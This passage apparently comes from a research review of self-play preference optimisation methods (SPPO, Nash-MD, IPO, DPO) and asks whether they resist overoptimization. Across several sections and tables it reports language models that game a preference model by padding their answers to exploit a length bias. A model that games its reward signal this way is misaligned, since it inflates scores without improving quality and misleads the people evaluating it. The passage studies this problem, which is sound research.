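Some self-play methods have no penalty for leaving the original model. In each round of SPPO, the ideal update multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × its win rate against the previous round's policy), then rescales the probabilities. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000, so a single round could in principle multiply the odds between two responses by e^1000. In practice, short rounds limit how far the policy moves, each with a very small learning rate and one pass over about 20,000 prompts.

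Self-play also weakens the ceiling because the opponent changes. Suppose a preference model adds one point of Bradley–Terry score for every extra 500 characters. An answer 2,000 characters longer than the reference policy's then wins 98.2 per cent of the time, and another 1,000 characters would add only 1.6 percentage points. Against an answer of its own length, the long answer wins half the time, and another 1,000 characters would raise that to 88 per cent. If a policy competes only with itself, the gain from padding therefore stays as large as it was at the start.

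A fixed opponent removes this incentive but can leave the policy with too little pressure to improve. Munos and colleagues compared several kinds of opponent on TL;DR, a dataset for training models to summarise text. Their main algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of its current and initial versions. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged the finished models. The table shows each model's win rate in per cent.

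| Opponent during training | Wins against the initial model | Wins against the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy only | 98.3 | 48.9 |
| Blend, 12.5% weight on the initial model | 98.2 | 59.8 |
| Blend, 75% weight on the initial model | 96.5 | 28.4 |
| Initial model only | 94.3 | 14.8 |

The policy trained only to beat the initial model beat it less often than any other trained model did. One likely reason is that a policy has little left to gain once it wins nearly every comparison. Giving the initial model a small weight in the opponent worked best, perhaps because this keeps the opponent somewhat close to the initial model while leaving room to improve.

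The results are less informative about RLHF. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison is hard to make fairly because one method used a preference model and the other a reward model, and the two models may have differed in quality. They did not intend the experiment to show that either method was better. The experiment also measured only how often a model judge preferred the finished policies, not whether quality rose and then fell during training.

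### The same target with opposite results

Wu and colleagues came closer to measuring overoptimization, because they used one model for training and others for evaluation. They trained Mistral-7B for three rounds with SPPO, DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), using PairRM to compare the responses in each round. IPO trains the policy towards a fixed gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, each measured relative to the reference policy. When developers repeat IPO on a policy's own responses, its target is the same Nash equilibrium as SPPO's.

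The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates, again with GPT-4 Turbo as opponent and judge, and average response lengths in characters. The last two columns show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Before training, the model had a win rate of 17.1 per cent and a GSM8K accuracy of 41.9 per cent, and its responses averaged 1,676 characters.

| Method | Win rate, round 1 | Win rate, round 3 | Length, round 1 | Length, round 3 | Maths, round 1 | Maths, round 3 |
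|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8 | 22.3 | 1,723 | 2,189 | 40.3 | 32.3 |
| IPO | 23.8 | 20.1 | 1,693 | 2,760 | 43.8 | 37.5 |
| SPPO | 24.8 | 28.5 | 1,855 | 2,163 | 43.8 | 42.7 |

When PairRM was the judge, every method beat its previous version in each round, and IPO's third version beat SPPO's. But IPO did worse each round when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and the results were adjusted for length, and IPO's answers grew 63 per cent longer between the first and third rounds. This is the pattern of overoptimization, in a method with a majority-based target. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers.

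SPPO did better than DPO on all these measures, which is evidence in favour of SPPO. But it is hard to attribute the improvement to SPPO's target or to a bounded training signal, since IPO has both and still failed. Unlike DPO's loss, IPO's stops rewarding a wider gap between the two responses once the gap reaches a fixed size, yet IPO's answers grew much longer.

Wu and colleagues suggest that SPPO's update rule keeps training more stable. Tuning could also have contributed, because they used PairRM to choose the settings for all three methods, and settings that encouraged long answers may have looked best for IPO. Estimating each win rate from two responses instead of five also shortened the third-round SPPO model's answers from an average of 2,163 characters to 1,961, while its adjusted win rate stayed almost the same.

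The SPPO paper also argues directly that SPPO had not overoptimized. When the third-round model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and only PairRM's top-ranked answer was kept, the adjusted win rate rose by 3.6 points, so PairRM could still pick out better answers among those the policy produced. But the same procedure also raised a DPO-trained model's win rate by 3.6 points, so it doesn't show that SPPO is more resistant to overoptimization. It is also weak evidence about what would happen if training continued.

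### After the third round

Tang and colleagues repeated the SPPO experiment on Mistral-7B with its default settings, but ran it for nine rounds instead of three.

| Round | Win rate adjusted for length (%) | Unadjusted win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 | 24.0 | 1,802 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 29.8 | 2,051 |
| 5 | 27.9 | 30.1 | 2,301 |
| 7 | 25.5 | 28.3 | 2,471 |
| 9 | 24.5 | 28.6 | 3,402 |

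The adjusted win rate peaked in round 3 and reached its lowest point, 22.9 per cent, in round 8. The unadjusted rate showed little of this decline because the judge tends to favour longer answers. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a difference of one point between rounds could be chance, but a fall of about five points is less likely to be.

Tang and colleagues hypothesize that overoptimization caused the decline. Confirming this would require knowing whether the answers kept improving by PairRM's own ratings after round 3, which they don't report. They had split the prompts into three sets, one for each of the original rounds, so reusing prompts in later rounds may also have contributed to the decline. Another language model judged the answers, and nobody measured what people thought of them.

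A penalty for moving away from the reference policy seems to help. Tang and colleagues report that reverse KL, the usual penalty, reduced the decline. They also give the example of a small mathematical game in which training uses slightly wrong payoffs. Without a penalty, the players approach the wrong equilibrium, while a well-chosen penalty stops them near the right one. But in this game the right equilibrium lies between the starting point and the wrong equilibrium, so a policy held between those two is bound to be fairly close to the right one. A real reference policy may not start in such a favorable position.

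The penalised models' higher adjusted win rates in round 3 are harder to explain as reduced overoptimization. The model trained with forward and reverse KL penalties also beat SPPO in 57 per cent of comparisons when PairRM was the judge. If SPPO had done worse at that stage because it exploited PairRM more, it should have had the advantage in those comparisons. The penalty may instead have made training more effective. On ArmoRM, a separate reward model, the two models had nearly equal overall scores of 0.719 and 0.716.

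The penalty didn't reliably keep answers short, either. When Tang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a reverse KL penalty, its third-round answers averaged 2,504 characters, compared with 2,066 under SPPO, but its adjusted win rate was also higher, at 43.7 per cent against 38.8. Longer answers alone therefore don't prove overoptimization. The evidence is stronger when answers grow longer while an independent measure of quality falls, as happened with IPO and in the later rounds of SPPO.

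Training against more opponents might also reduce overoptimization. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a policy against several opponents at once, such as its own earlier versions, because they think a single opponent can make training oscillate and explore too narrowly. Keeping older opponents could reduce the policy's incentive to pad its answers, since a long answer already beats their shorter ones and making it longer would improve its win rate less. But if the preference model favours length, the longest answer still beats those of every opponent.

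*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* includes a KL penalty in its objective, which the paper says "prevents over-optimization". But the basic update rule has no such term. It starts from a base policy and then, like SPPO, moves away from recent policies in each round, so its steps can add up. The paper also lets developers add scores from a reward model, and if those scores have no upper limit, there is no limit on how strongly training can promote a response. The paper reports better results than earlier Nash methods on instruction-following benchmarks, but these results don't show how the models would respond to further training against a flawed preference model.

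None of these experiments plots real quality against KL distance for both a Nash method and RLHF, so the claim that Nash methods better resist overoptimization remains untested. To test it, researchers could repeat the set-up that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used, with a large preference model in place of human judgement. They would train a small reward model and a small preference model on the same labels, optimise a policy against each, and check whether quality, as judged by the large model, starts to fall at the same distance from the reference policy. A third policy, trained on a reward with a fixed upper limit, would show whether any advantage came from the game or only from the limit.
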